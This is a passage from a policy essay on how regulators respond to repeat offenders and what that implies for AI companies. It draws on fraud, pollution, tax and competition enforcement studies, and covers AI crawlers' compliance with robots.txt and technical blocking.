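*Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment* (Wang, Ashton and Jaafar, 2023) covers 1,010 decisions against 687 Chinese listed companies for accounting fraud between 2007 and 2019. About 32% of the decisions concerned a repeat offence, and more than half of the repeat offences came within two years of the previous sanction.

China punishes such fraud at three levels. In the worst cases, the national securities regulator imposes fines and formal warnings. A formal warning here is itself a penalty rather than notice of one. The regulator's regional offices handle moderate cases, mostly with rectification notices that order the company to correct the problem. If it doesn't, a heavier sanction can follow. In minor cases, the stock exchanges publicly criticise or condemn the company.

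Wang and colleagues reported that fines and formal warnings reduced reoffending most. They reported that rectification notices and similar measures also reduced it, while censure by the exchanges was associated with more reoffending. If these findings are right, quite small penalties can work, since the law capped the fines at 600,000 yuan (about $87,000) for the whole period. The result for rectification notices would be especially useful to AI regulators, because such a notice resembles a warning backed by a credible threat.

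But the study's figures make its result for fines hard to believe. About 43% of the cases that ended in a fine or formal warning were repeat offences, a higher share than among all cases. Yet the main statistical model estimates that these punishments reduce repeat offending so much that almost none of those cases should have been repeat offences. Adjusting for a company's size and governance should not account for that gap, so the data or the model may contain an error.

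Timing is also a problem, because the study appears to compare the punishment in each case with whether that same case was a repeat offence. A punishment can't deter the offence that led to it. The comparison may instead reflect how regulators treat companies they have dealt with before. Rectification notices made up 43% of the punishments that repeat offenders received for their first offence, but only 32% of those for later ones. A regulator that has already sent a company one notice may see little point in sending another. That would make the notices look effective even if companies ignored them.

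The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Lund and Sarin compare large companies with small ones, Simpson and Koper look at what preceded a company's next antitrust case, and Wang and colleagues compare types of punishment. As with the paper mills, nobody assigned the punishments at random, and a company's record probably influenced which punishment it received.

### Whether a second offence should cost more

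Most legal systems punish a repeat offence more heavily. American workplace safety law, for instance, allows up to ten times the base penalty. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, argued that standard economics points the other way. In the usual model the best fine makes the expected penalty equal to the harm, so that a company offends only when its gain is greater than the damage it does. If h is the harm and p the probability of detection and punishment, the best fine s is:

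s = h / p

If an offence does $100,000 of harm and the company has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine should be $1 million. But regulators watch known offenders more closely. If that raises the chance to 25%, the fine for a repeat offence should fall to $400,000. Dana thought this argument for lower repeat fines was strongest for regulatory offences, such as pollution, which often stay hidden unless someone inspects. Psychology strengthens the argument, because people tend to be too optimistic about getting away with something until they are caught, and then give that recent experience too much weight.

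Dana also gave two reasons for raising penalties with each conviction. A first conviction damages a company's reputation more than a fourth does, so the legal penalty may have to rise to keep the total punishment the same. And rising penalties express the view that the conduct is morally wrong, which may lead some people to comply without any threat.

The case for a smaller second fine is weak for a well-known AI company that has ignored warnings. Someone has already detected its conduct, so the remaining doubt is whether a sanction will follow, and Lund and Sarin suggest that repeat offenders may get better at negotiating with prosecutors. Dana's calculation also assumes that the first fine was about right. If that fine was far too small, the second should be larger, even if detection has become more likely.

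Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, considered the burden that sanctions place on the regulator. Imposing a fine takes staff time, negotiation and sometimes a court case, and it can anger politicians. The regulator takes on that burden only when someone breaks the rule, so threatening a company that rarely offends uses few resources. If a company offends every few months, the regulator has to carry out the threat again and again.

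In their model a regulator with a fixed budget tries to minimise the number of violations. Let P be the expected penalty for a violation, V the number of violations, and d the number of violations prevented when P rises by one dollar. The regulator imposes PV in fines altogether. Raising P by a dollar adds V to that total, but the violations it prevents save Pd. Dividing the net increase by d gives the extra fines needed to prevent one more violation:

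Extra fines = V / d − P

If this number is higher for one group of companies than for another, the regulator could prevent more violations by shifting effort to the cheaper group. Shimshack and Ward estimated the terms for 1,001 large American industrial plants between 2000 and 2006. They classed a plant as a frequent violator if it had at least four months with a serious water pollution violation, which about a fifth of the plants did. Putting their estimates into the formula gives:

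| | Infrequent violators | Frequent violators |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations per plant per month | 0.0041 | 0.1307 |
| Average penalty per violation | $498 | $3,076 |
| Extra fines needed to prevent one more violation | about $3,000 | about $31,900 |

An additional dollar of penalties deterred about ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. A given percentage increase in the expected penalty prevented about nineteen times as many violations at a frequent violator's plant as at an infrequent violator's. But frequent violators broke the rules about thirty-two times as often, and regulators were already imposing much larger fines on them, so the same percentage increase required far more dollars in penalties.

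Shimshack and Ward's result is about where to direct a little extra effort when regulators are already far harsher on frequent violators. It doesn't mean that first-time offenders should pay more than repeat offenders, and Shimshack and Ward explicitly say they are not suggesting this. The result also depends on regulators being able to detect violations cheaply through self-reporting, which AI regulators often can't do.

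Two other differences make the result harder to apply to AI. The model counts violations, which were similarly severe in both groups of plants, but an AI company that offends often may have hundreds of millions of users, while its more careful competitors have far fewer. The model also sets a separate threat for each group, but Shimshack and Ward's earlier study of paper mills suggested that companies learn how tough a regulator is from how it treats others. If the best-known offender in AI repeatedly escapes punishment, other companies will find threats against them harder to believe. Shimshack and Ward's later result is a better argument for fining a few first-time offenders than for giving up on the persistent ones.

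### Meta's three privacy proceedings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken escalating action against Facebook's parent company, Meta. In 2012 it settled a case about Facebook's privacy practices with an order that imposed rules but no fine. In 2019 it announced a second settlement, for $5 billion, over violations of the first order. A federal court approved the second settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*.

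This fine came to about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $56 billion, while the repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's study paid 0.55% on average. (Their study covers criminal cases, so it would not have counted Facebook's civil settlements.) In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the new order as well. Meta's lawyer said the company "vigorously" disputes the allegations, according to the FTC's 2024 hearing transcript. If the allegations are true, even a fine this large did not secure full compliance.

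Instead of fining Meta again, the FTC proposed to stop it making money from young users' data and to limit its use of facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. The commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the proceeding. But one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the restriction on minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier orders or violations, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

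Meta originally had 30 days to answer. After several extensions, it answered on April 1, 2024, almost eleven months after the proceeding began (FTC, 2024). By then it had also sued to stop the proceeding as unconstitutional. A judge refused to pause the proceeding in March 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Second Bid to Thwart FTC's Change to Privacy Pact* (2024). He wrote that if the FTC was right about the risk to consumers' privacy, the public interest favoured letting it continue. Meta appealed.

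The FTC decided in January 2025 that it could change its 2020 settlement with Meta. Its new chair agreed, as the legal news service MLex reported in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, so the dispute continued under new leadership. An appeals court later revived Meta's lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed. In April 2026, nearly three years after the FTC began the proceeding, the government was asking the lower court to reject a new request from Meta to halt it, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

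Meta's objection is serious because it concerns whether an agency can rewrite a settlement that both sides accepted. But Meta would have had a strong reason to litigate even with a weaker case, because delaying a ban lets a company keep earning from the banned activity, while delaying a fine saves it roughly the interest on the money. A regulator that turns from fines to restrictions should therefore expect a longer legal fight. When an agency first settles with an AI company, the company still wants a settlement, so the agency could shorten a later fight by specifying in the original order which restrictions will follow a breach.

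## Escalating from advice to loss of licence: responsive regulation and its tests

An agency that specifies in advance what will follow a breach is already using part of responsive regulation, the approach Ayres and Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators start with persuasion, escalate if the company doesn't respond, and relent when it does. The evidence that escalation can work is stronger than the evidence that regulators practise it.

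### One company at six levels

The best-known enforcement pyramid runs from persuasion through warning letters and civil penalties to criminal penalties and loss of licence, as Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes. Imagine a company whose chatbot advises people on doses of medicine, under a licence from a health regulator. The chatbot sometimes recommends adult doses for children. In the worst case, the company and the regulator go through every level:

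| Level | Time | What the regulator does | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Week 1 | Shows the company the wrong answers and asks for a fix within a month | Promises a fix but doesn't deliver one |
| Warning letter | Week 5 | Cites the rule, sets a deadline and names the fine that will follow | Adds a disclaimer |
| Civil penalty | Month 4 | Fines the company | Pays and carries on |
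| Criminal penalty | Month 10 | Prosecutes the company for knowingly breaking the rule | Pleads guilty and carries on |
| Licence suspension | Month 18 | Takes the chatbot off the market until it passes an outside test | Relaunches it under another name |
| Licence revocation | Month 24 | Ends the company's right to offer it | Closes the product |

Few companies should get this far. The pyramid is wide at the base because regulators should settle most cases there. Advice takes less of the regulator's time than a fine, and the company may not have known about the fault. An immediate fine might also antagonise a company that would have fixed the problem within a week. Starting with advice also helps the regulator find out why the company hasn't complied. A meeting with the chief executive deals with a warning that got lost, and a letter citing the rule gives a company that disagrees a chance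 to make its case. Neither will change the behaviour of a company that has already decided the penalty is worth paying.

The top of the pyramid matters for that company. Suppose its chatbot earns $2 million a month and it expects at most one $5 million fine a year. It will pay the fine, so it has no reason to answer a letter that threatens one. A suspension would stop the income altogether, so if the company believes one could follow, it has a reason to answer the same letter. Braithwaite writes in *responsive regulation*, on his website, that signalling the capacity to escalate motivates companies to cooperate at the base of the pyramid.

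If the company fixes the fault in month 5, after the fine, the regulator should stop escalating and go back to ordinary checks. Game theorists call this pattern tit for tat, because each side answers cooperation with cooperation and defiance with punishment. If the regulator prosecuted anyway, the company would have gained little by complying, and other companies would notice. The regulator should still record the breach, because otherwise a company could face only the mildest measures forever by fixing each fault just before the deadline and then introducing another.

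Braithwaite regards flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. He also argues that without third parties in the process, companies will use their money to capture the regulator. But the clearest predictions about ignored warnings come from the pyramid.

### A letter compared with a visit

A tax experiment in the United States shows what a warning can achieve when no heavier step follows it. Boning, Guyton and colleagues, in *Heard it through the Grapevine*, worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on 12,172 firms that seemed at risk of falling behind on payroll taxes and the income tax they withhold from wages. In early 2015 the IRS sent a randomly chosen third of the firms a letter. It noted that the firm's deposits had fallen, and explained its responsibilities and the possible penalties. Another third received a visit from a revenue officer, and the rest heard nothing.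 The effects, compared with no contact, were:

| | Letter | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax per firm, first quarter | $94 | $3,686 |
| Extra tax per firm, fourth quarter | $177 | $1,652 |
| Extra tax per firm, whole year | $322 | $10,233 |
| Increase in share of firms paying any tax, first quarter | 3 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Cost of each contact to the IRS | $4 | $220 |

None of the estimated dollar effects of letters is statistically distinguishable from zero. Letters led a few more firms to pay something, but only for one quarter. Firms that still looked risky after the first quarter received the same treatment again. These were 28% of the firms that had received a letter, 28% of those the IRS had left alone, and 19% of those it had visited. The second letter seems to have had little or no effect.

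Visits also raised payments from firms that the IRS hadn't visited. The other clients of a visited firm's tax preparer together paid about $12,300 more over the year, a larger increase than the visited firm's own. Letters had no measurable effect of this kind on total payments.

Letters may still be worth sending because they cost so little, though their true return could easily be zero. If the $322 estimate is right, each dollar spent on letters brought in about $80, compared with about $102 for visits once the preparers' other clients are included.

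The visit was also fairly gentle and belongs near the base of the pyramid, since the officer's main job was to explain the collection process, discuss the firm's deposits and gather basic information. It probably worked better than a letter because it showed the firm that someone was looking at its case, whereas a letter can be taken for a routine mailing. An AI regulator that has already sent two letters might do better to ask for a meeting than to send a third.

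The experiment didn't test escalation, however. Firms that ignored the letter got another letter, and none got a visit for ignoring it. Boning and colleagues acknowledge that letters and visits might affect each other if one led to the other. A letter might work much better if firms knew an officer would come next.

Private companies that write to AI firms will probably get a weaker response than the IRS did. The IRS can impose penalties, and the duty to hand over withheld tax is much clearer than most of the law on AI. On the other hand, some of the firms in the experiment may not have had the cash to pay, whereas an AI company can often switch off a feature the same day.

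### Whether regulators and companies follow the theory

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured firms' perceptions of how an agency reacted to them during an investigation and how it then reacted to their responses. They distinguished a tit-for-tat version of responsive regulation from one based on restorative justice, in which the offender faces up to the harm and repairs it.

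They found little tit for tat in practice. Where it did happen, a small amount of evidence suggested that it improved firms' behaviour, but it didn't improve their attitudes. Restorative treatment seemed to improve attitudes but not behaviour. Behaviour matters more to someone harmed by a product, so the results slightly favour tit for tat. They only weakly support the theory as a whole, partly because it is hard to test when regulators seldom follow it. Firms' perceptions may also be wrong, since a manager may remember the fine and forget that the agency relented afterwards.

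In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). Businesses that saw the ACCC as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes as well, but only a minority saw it that way. It's hard to know whether this view of the ACCC led to the better attitudes or followed from them, because a company that already takes the law seriously may also think better of the regulator.

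One reason for the gap between theory and practice may be that the theory is hard for officials to apply. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009) identifies three assumptions behind the theory: that someone can determine the right enforcement style, that officials can apply it, and that they can control the unintended consequences. The first is especially hard to satisfy with AI. A company that says it is still working on a fix may be telling the truth, since faults in a model can be hard to remove. A regulator that can't test the model won't know whether to wait or escalate.

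Braithwaite's website lists the 2016 meta-analysis as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, but the study doesn't show that escalating in order works better than using the same measures in some other way. He was more careful in his essay on the meta-analysis, where he treated exactly how to combine punishment and persuasion as a question for further research.

### What would happen without escalation

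The best evidence for escalation comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes high fines on repeat offenders and designates them "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if the EPA treated repeat offenders like other violators. The study covered 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo.

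In Blundell and colleagues' model, a plant repeatedly decides whether to invest in pollution controls now or wait. Investing costs money immediately but makes later fines and high-priority status less likely. They estimated how costly investment, fines and high-priority status were to different plants, and found that all three were costly to most. They then simulated enforcement that did not depend on a plant's record.

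If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant instead, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519%.

An example with invented figures shows how escalation can be so effective. A plant accidentally exceeds its limit. It can repair the fault for $80,000, or leave it and exceed the limit again next year.

| | $50,000 for each violation | Nothing for the first, $100,000 for the second |
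|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving the fault after the first violation | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of repairing it | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| What the plant does | Leaves it | Repairs it |
| Violations | 2 | 1 |
| Fines paid | $100,000 | $0 |

The plant must pay the first fine whether or not it makes the repair, so the fine gives it no reason to do so. Moving the whole penalty to the second violation makes the repair worthwhile, and once the plant makes it, the regulator never has to collect the penalty.

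This works because the first violation was an accident. Blundell and colleagues likewise assume, in the simple version of their model, that new violations happen by chance. But an AI company that knowingly launches an unlawful product commits its first violation by choice, and a regulator that always starts with advice lets it keep the profits. If there is good evidence that the company knew, the regulator should start higher up the pyramid.

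The large percentages also come from a simulation and depend on plants weighing future penalties roughly as the model assumes. Pollution controls are a lasting improvement, but an AI company may update its product every few weeks, so a regulator would have to check that an old fault hadn't come back.

### Escalation and cheaper threats

Blundell and colleagues' results can be consistent, despite the apparent conflict, with Shimshack and Ward's finding that extra penalties prevent more violations when regulators aim them at plants that rarely offend. That finding was about a small shift in effort, whereas Blundell and colleagues estimated the effect of removing the harsher treatment of repeat offenders altogether. Such treatment can be very valuable overall even if increasing it slightly would achieve little.

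The threats to the two groups are also connected, which Shimshack and Ward's model leaves out. In Blundell and colleagues' model, a plant with a good record has a reason to invest because it doesn't want to become a high priority violator. The treatment of persistent offenders is therefore part of the threat against occasional ones.

A regulator with a small budget should therefore respond reliably to first offences, where modest penalties have the most effect, and keep a much heavier sanction for companies that continue to offend. It should also be ready to change the kind of sanction. A suspension, for example, can stop the offences, so the regulator doesn't have to impose a new fine each time.

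### When companies reject the rule

Escalation can also turn companies against the regulator. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, starts from the familiar deterrence trap, in which a fine large enough to deter may be more than the company can pay, and then it hurts employees and creditors. A regulator can get round this by adding moral pressure, such as publicising the offence, insisting on an admission and pursuing the individuals involved. But this can lead to what Parker calls the compliance trap. If businesses don't think the conduct is wrong and politicians don't support the regulator, companies will see the pressure as unfair, and they may resist it and lobby against the regulator.

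Her evidence comes from 83 interviews about the ACCC's work between 1997 and 2003, particularly four price-fixing and market-sharing cases that people regarded as successes. The penalties were small compared with the cartels' estimated profits, which were more than twice the fines in electrical transformers and more than fifty times the fines in fire protection. Companies usually settled anyway, largely because of the publicity, legal costs and demands on managers' time. The ACCC first asked the transport company TNT for A$23 million and settled for A$6 million in a single afternoon. TNT then announced that it accepted no guilt and believed it could have won.

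Meanwhile, big businesses complained to ministers, including the prime minister. The government ordered a review of competition law, which led to changes in the ACCC's procedures. It reappointed the ACCC's combative chair, Allan Fels, for less than four years instead of the usual five, and it didn't reappoint his deputy, whose post stayed vacant for three years. Parker argues that a regulator in this position can enforce the law less strictly, fall back on formal court cases, or try to change what businesses believe. The last option works only with political support that the regulator can't create on its own.

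There is good evidence of the lobbying, but the evidence that moral pressure reduced compliance is weaker. It comes largely from interviews with business lawyers and compliance advisers, whose clients had reasons to complain. Parker also reports that managers had come to take competition law much more seriously, and that the government planned to make cartels a crime. The backlash seems to have harmed the ACCC's leaders more than it harmed compliance.

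Parker advises refusing settlements in which a company admits the conduct only for the purposes of the case, and giving regulators a full range of sanctions, including criminal ones. She values criminal penalties mainly because they show that society takes the offence seriously. They may not deter much by themselves. Later research by Beaton-Wells and Parker raised serious questions about whether they deter cartels, according to an abstract posted by Sokol. Parker's most encouraging example involved no heavy penalty. After an insurer's agents misled Aboriginal customers, its senior executives travelled to remote communities to meet the customers, apologised publicly and paid generous compensation.

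The compliance trap is probably a bigger problem for some AI rules than for others. A company may sincerely regard collecting public data as legitimate and resent a fine for it, but few would defend a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses to children. Regulatory entrepreneurs plan to lobby from the start, so a gentler regulator would still face their opposition.

### No licence to take away

The enforcement pyramid also needs a severe sanction at the top, such as loss of licence. Black and Baldwin (2007) point out that regulators may have limited legal powers, and that several agencies that struggle to coordinate may share enforcement. Most AI products don't need a licence, so a regulator usually has none to revoke. Driverless cars are an exception in places where they need permits.

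A regulator may not dare to ban a product that millions of people use, even if it has the power to, and the company will know that. Threats of smaller restrictions are more credible. A regulator might switch off one feature, stop new sign-ups or bar sales to one group of customers, which would reduce the company's income without taking the product away from everyone.

Braithwaite proposes that weak regulators use "networked escalation", bringing in other organisations to add pressure they can't apply alone. He developed the idea for poor countries that struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. For an AI product, these organisations could include app stores, cloud providers, insurers and foreign regulators. But they have their own interests, and an app store that takes a share of a product's sales may be reluctant to remove it.

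### Slow steps and fast products

The imaginary company in the table offered its chatbot for almost eighteen months before the regulator suspended it, which is long enough for a product to reach a great many people. The regulator could set shorter deadlines at the lower levels, but it can't do much to speed up a prosecution or an appeal.

It could also skip levels. Braithwaite calls only for a presumption in favour of trying the lower levels first, although *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes enforcement under the model as always beginning at the bottom. A serious danger to the public seems a good reason to set Braithwaite's presumption aside.

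Some regulators have reversed the pyramid, starting with strict enforcement and easing it later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew the firms' attitudes and plans for complying. An AI regulator could similarly limit a new product to a small number of users and relax the limit as the company showed that it fixed faults promptly. This would delay harmless products as well as dangerous ones, so it makes most sense where a later penalty couldn't undo the harm. The regulator would also need the power to restrict a product before anything has gone wrong.

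## AI crawlers: a written request compared with a technical block

Website owners, unlike most AI regulators, can keep an AI product out before anything has gone wrong. They can publish a request that AI companies stay away, or they can refuse to send those companies the page. Site owners have tried both on the same companies, which allows a fairly direct comparison between a warning and a technical barrier, meaning a measure that makes the unwanted conduct harder. The barrier works better, although it often fails against crawlers that the site can't recognise.

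### A request with no penalty attached

AI crawlers are programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by purpose. Some collect text and images to train models, and some build the index for an AI search engine. Others, often called page fetchers, load a page when a user asks a chatbot a question that the page might answer.

Site owners list what crawlers should leave alone in a plain text file called robots.txt, which sits at a standard address on the site. Two lines are enough to ban OpenAI's training crawler:

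```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second covers the whole site. This ban doesn't apply to ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, which needs a separate line. A site owner therefore has to track the names of dozens of crawlers, or ban all of them and risk disappearing from search engines.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and the file carries no penalty for ignoring it. In Becker's model, such a warning changes nothing because the probability of punishment stays close to zero. The law may eventually add a penalty. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research arguing that violations may have legal consequences, and Liu and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers required signatories to respect robots.txt. But a site owner who wants compensation will usually have to sue on other grounds,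 such as copyright.

Many site owners never send the warning. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and 59% had not heard of robots.txt. Squarespace, a website host, offers a single button that adds a ban on AI crawlers, but only 17% of the 293 Squarespace artists' sites in their sample had used it. Carbonmade, another host, bans two AI crawlers on every artist's site by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) separates owners who write their own file from those who copy one, switch on a setting or merely choose a platform. An AI company could argue that a default ban is weak evidence of what the owner wants, but by the same reasoning it can't treat a missing ban as consent.

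### How often crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 bots that identified themselves, using 40 days of logs from 36 websites. On one of these sites, they made the robots.txt instructions stricter in steps, ending with a ban on crawling the whole site. Compliance fell overall as the instructions became stricter, but AI assistants and the crawlers that collect AI training data complied best with the full ban. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

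The overall decline in compliance may be partly an artefact rather than defiance. A crawler that happens to visit slowly complies with a request to slow down even if it never reads it, but it can comply with a full ban only by staying off the site. The strictness test also covered only one site, and bots that identify themselves probably behave better than bots that don't.

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the University of California San Diego, tested AI crawlers more directly. They built two websites, one that banned all crawlers and one that banned each AI crawler by name, and recorded which crawlers visited between September 2024 and March 2025. In November 2024 they also asked chatbots to open the banned pages.

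| Type of crawler | Tested | Followed the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Came uninvited, mostly to collect training data | 9 | 7 |
| Built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant | 2 | 2 |
| Run by other companies for apps in ChatGPT's store | 23 | 1 |

Of the crawlers that visited without the researchers' prompting, ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded the robots.txt file and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed the file's ban when the researchers sent it to the site.

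Twenty of the 23 crawlers behind the store's apps never requested robots.txt, and another tried to but had a bug. Many of their operators may not have written the code to read the file. If so, the warning never reached them, and a stricter version would make no difference. The large developers' compliance is harder to explain with Becker's model, since they gained nothing obvious from complying. They may have complied because losing one site out of millions hardly affects a training set, while open defiance would have given the publishers suing them another argument.

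A company gives up more by complying with robots.txt when a user has asked about a particular page. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. OpenAI says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow it.

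Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, checked these positions between September and November 2026. They asked the companies' models about pages on two sites the researchers controlled, and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it, and the researchers saw no such request from xAI's. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so no fetcher violated a ban, but a fetcher that doesn't check robots.txt has no obvious way to comply with one.

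OpenAI's argument has some merit, because ordinary browsers also ignore robots.txt and nobody objects. But a browser shows the page and its advertisements to a person, whereas a fetcher passes the page to software that writes a summary. Anthropic's practice also shows that a company can offer this kind of assistant and still respect robots.txt. The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because it dropped the commitment in a year when user-triggered fetches grew more than fifteenfold on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. A court ruling would be the best test of whether the disagreement is sincere.

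Data from TollBit, which monitors bots and sells AI companies access to publishers' pages, suggest that AI bots' compliance with robots.txt has worsened. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the share was 30% by the last quarter of 2025.

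TollBit found that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had banned them from. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them. The 15% appears to be a share of fetchers, not requests, and it leaves out training crawlers and other regions, so it doesn't show that compliance improved after 2025.

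TollBit has an interest in high numbers, and its customers are publishers who want AI companies to pay. Only 456 of the nearly 4,000 publishers in its data were European, according to Digiday. TollBit also counts every request to a banned page as a bypass, even when the company never promised to stay away. A newer bot can have a low count because few sites ban it, even if it doesn't respect bans. For example, only 9% of European sites ban Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. Still, the rise is too large to dismiss, and the change in OpenAI's fetcher between the two university studies supports it.

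### What a block can stop

A technical block doesn't depend on the crawler operator's cooperation. When a request arrives, the site's server, or an intermediary such as Cloudflare, checks whether it comes from an unwanted bot. The simplest checks use the program's stated name and its internet address. More advanced systems also examine technical details of the browser and the visitor's behavior. The site can then respond to a suspected bot with an error, a puzzle to solve, or a decoy page.

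Liu and colleagues estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites were using a technical block against two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. Only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so most had blocked them without making a written request. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025.

Chen and colleagues' tests show why an owner might prefer a block. They recorded how each company's fetcher behaved, including when their server refused a request or reported the page missing:

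| Fetcher | Requests robots.txt | Gives its own name | Typical requests per question | Requests when the server returns an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | No | No | 6 | 4 to 14 |

OpenAI's fetcher never checked the written request, but it stopped after being refused once. In this case, a technical block works immediately, and without legal costs, on a company that no longer responds to the warning. Fines are rarely both as certain and as fast.

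xAI's fetcher is a much harder case. It presents itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking the addresses of data centres would miss most of them. It sends several requests at once whether or not the first succeeds, so the extra ones aren't necessarily attempts to get round a refusal. But a site that can't tell the fetcher from a reader can't block it without turning readers away as well.

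Crawler operators can also pay for disguise: TollBit describes services that rent out remotely controlled browsers or crawl for a client, and some of them offer to defeat anti-bot tools. AI browsers that run on the user's own computer look like the user to a website. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also centred on failure to announce an AI agent. TollBit argues that blocking has helped push developers towards disguised browsers. If so, blocking looks more successful than it is, because some of the traffic it seems to have stopped has only stopped identifying itself.

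Blocking a crawler that has more than one purpose can harm the site. Googlebot gathers pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products, so a site that blocks it may vanish from search results. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 review by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear published by Cloudflare, puts Google's share of referral traffic at about 88% and reports that mixed-use crawlers account for over 36% of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network. Almost no website bans Googlebot completely, according to Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*. Google offers a separate robots.txt entry for refusing AI training, but compliance is voluntary.

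A block also comes too late for pages a company has already copied. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, and that an outdated copy can keep appearing in answers for 30 minutes to a day or more. Data already used for training may stay in use for years.

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, is trying to combine many sites' small blocks into a large one. Since September 15, 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with advertisements, for sites that newly join. It now also blocks mixed-use crawlers, such as Googlebot, for customers who choose to block training. Cloudflare calls the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth", which is probably right for a developer that needs fresh pages. Trusted status is the closest thing crawlers have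 to a revocable licence. Withdrawing it is an example of Braithwaite's networked escalation, although Cloudflare has interests on both sides, since it sells blocking tools and counts nearly 80% of leading AI companies among its customers.

### The cost of keeping crawlers out

Crawlers can overload a site that is left open to them. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed organisations that run online collections and found that large numbers of bots had knocked some of the collections offline. Many of the organisations had not noticed the growth in bot traffic until that happened.

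A site that bans AI crawlers may lose readers, though. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 American newspaper sites, about three quarters of which had banned AI crawlers. They compared traffic before and after each ban with traffic at sites that had not yet banned crawlers or never did. Within six weeks of a ban, weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites.

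The study tested bans in robots.txt, not network-level blocking. Its estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from about 1% to 13%. Part of the fall could reflect fewer bot visits rather than fewer human ones, so Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with a panel of households whose browsing a research company records. The estimate was similar but not statistically significant. The main effect was also not significant after about 20 weeks, and the study found no loss at smaller news sites.

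Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots mention a newspaper less often after it bans their crawlers, so fewer people think of visiting it. Six weeks seems very quick for that. Most of the bans date from 2023, and a ban on a training crawler couldn't remove a newspaper from models that OpenAI had already trained. Their main analysis stops at May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results, so the loss of visits could be larger or smaller today.

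Even a modest loss from a ban matters, because how much a publisher loses depends on the companies that respect the ban. OpenAI's search crawler respects robots.txt, so a newspaper that bans it drops out of ChatGPT's search answers. If the newspaper also bans ChatGPT-User, OpenAI may fetch its pages anyway, leaving the newspaper with less visibility and little added control. Some publishers in Zhao and Berman's study lifted their bans in 2024.

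### A $1.5 billion settlement and what it taught

Owners who can't keep a company out can still demand money afterwards. In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors over pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries between 2021 and 2022. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 titles at about $3,000 each and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not any models.

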